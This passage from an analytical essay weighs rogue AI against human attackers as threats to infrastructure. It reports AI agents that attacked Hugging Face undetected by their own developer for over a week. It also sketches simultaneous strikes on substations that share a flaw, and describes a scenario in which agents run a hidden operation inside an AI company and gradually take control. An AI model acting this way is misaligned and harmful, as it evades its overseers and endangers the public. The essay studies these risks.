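| No fear of arrest | AI agents | Only the frequency, unless the AI has a state's skill |

Human attackers have more of the traits that make a single attack severe. A rogue AI could make an attack worse mainly by striking many places at once.

### When people and AI work together

Some would say that this comparison is false because AI mostly makes human attackers stronger. A person with AI agents has the abilities of both. They can carry a transmitter to a crane, use what they know from an old job and leave the network part of the attack to the agents. With such help, Boden might have attacked every council that used the same controls, though he would still have needed to get within radio range or find a connection.

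Attacks on machinery so far support this objection. In Monterrey and in the attacks on Siemens controllers, people chose to attack and used AI as a tool. A human attacker also solves the AI's hardest problems by supplying money, physical labor and a motive. For the next few years, a skilled group with good AI agents will probably be more dangerous to a waterworks than rogue software on its own.

How much AI adds varies a lot between the six attacks. It would have made little difference to the driver in Nice, who needed a driving licence and a crowd, or to Lubitz, who was already a pilot. It would help most with attacks like the one at Maroochy, where the attacker has to understand a control system. AI models have already learned part of this from manuals.

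Despite this objection, rogue software is different from misuse. No person chose Hugging Face as a target, and OpenAI, the company responsible, didn't know about the attack for more than a week. The defences also differ, because prison may deter a person who misuses AI and a supplier can close their account, whereas OpenAI had to find and stop its own agents.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what would do most for AI security. The answers cover both dangers, and include better information-sharing about attacks that use AI and research, ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness, on AI agents that attack the systems they run on. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell such services, including Irregular, Anthropic's partner in the tests that reached real companies. The ranking is therefore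 weak evidence of how large either danger is, but it suggests that people in the field think both are worth addressing.

If AI makes human attackers more capable, the baseline of harm that rogue humans can do also rises. A rogue AI could then stay within that baseline and still do a good deal more harm than rogue humans did in 2016.

### The worst attack so far is not a ceiling

The other objection is that past human harm is a poor guide to the most harm that an actor able to strike many places at once could do. It has been a poor guide even for humans. As of August 2001, the deadliest terrorist attacks on record had killed a few hundred people each, including the 1985 bombing of an Air India flight, which killed 329. The September 11 attacks killed at least seven times as many people as any of them.

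Statistics on terrorism suggest that this was not a freak. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, and his colleagues found in 2007 that deaths per attack roughly follow a power law. Among attacks that kill at least some given number of people, the share that kill at least *k* times as many is about

share = k^(−1.4)

For *k* = 10 the share is about one in 25. Attacks ten times as deadly are therefore much rarer, but not rare enough to rule out. Clauset and Ryan Woodard later estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack as deadly as 11 September in the four decades after 1968. The formula must fail at some point, since no attack can kill more people than exist. It is also based on human attackers with human limits, so it gives no estimate for AI, but it is a good reason not to assume that the largest past event is the largest possible one.

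Striking many places at once could also make each strike worse. Suppose a hundred attacks each cut power to 100,000 people for four days, as the Moore County gunmen did. If the attacks were spread over a year, neighbouring utilities could lend crews and spare parts each time. At 10 deaths per day for every million people without power, about 400 people would die. If all hundred happened on one night, ten million people would lose power and few crews would be free to help elsewhere. If this made the outages three times as long, about 1,200 people would die, even if the daily death rate didn't rise. An AI couldn't fire the shots, but it might open breakers at a hundred substations if they shared a flaw.

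That condition limits this objection. The 700 agents in July all attacked one company, while the hackers behind the French refrigerator attack, presumably far fewer, hit about 700 sites in one night. Shared flaws therefore matter more than the number of attackers, and human hackers can already exploit them. The most harm an AI could do by attacking weak, standard equipment may not be much greater than what a state's hackers could do. Against varied equipment, an AI could do far more harm than those hackers if its agents learnt to deal with hundreds of different designs at the same time.

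Cotra fears a larger harm, an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. Agents would keep a hidden operation running there, bring newer models into it and gradually gain control of the company, while governments and armies came to depend on its systems. She feels that the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to such a takeover, but stresses that this is her personal view. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) rightly notes that this too is a personal judgement, and that one incident isn't enough to estimate the rate of future catastrophes.

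Cotra's scenario requires several steps that nobody has observed, and it doesn't involve hijacked bulldozers or pumps. But if an AI did gain control of armed forces, the right comparison would be a state at war, not a lone driver or a band of hijackers.
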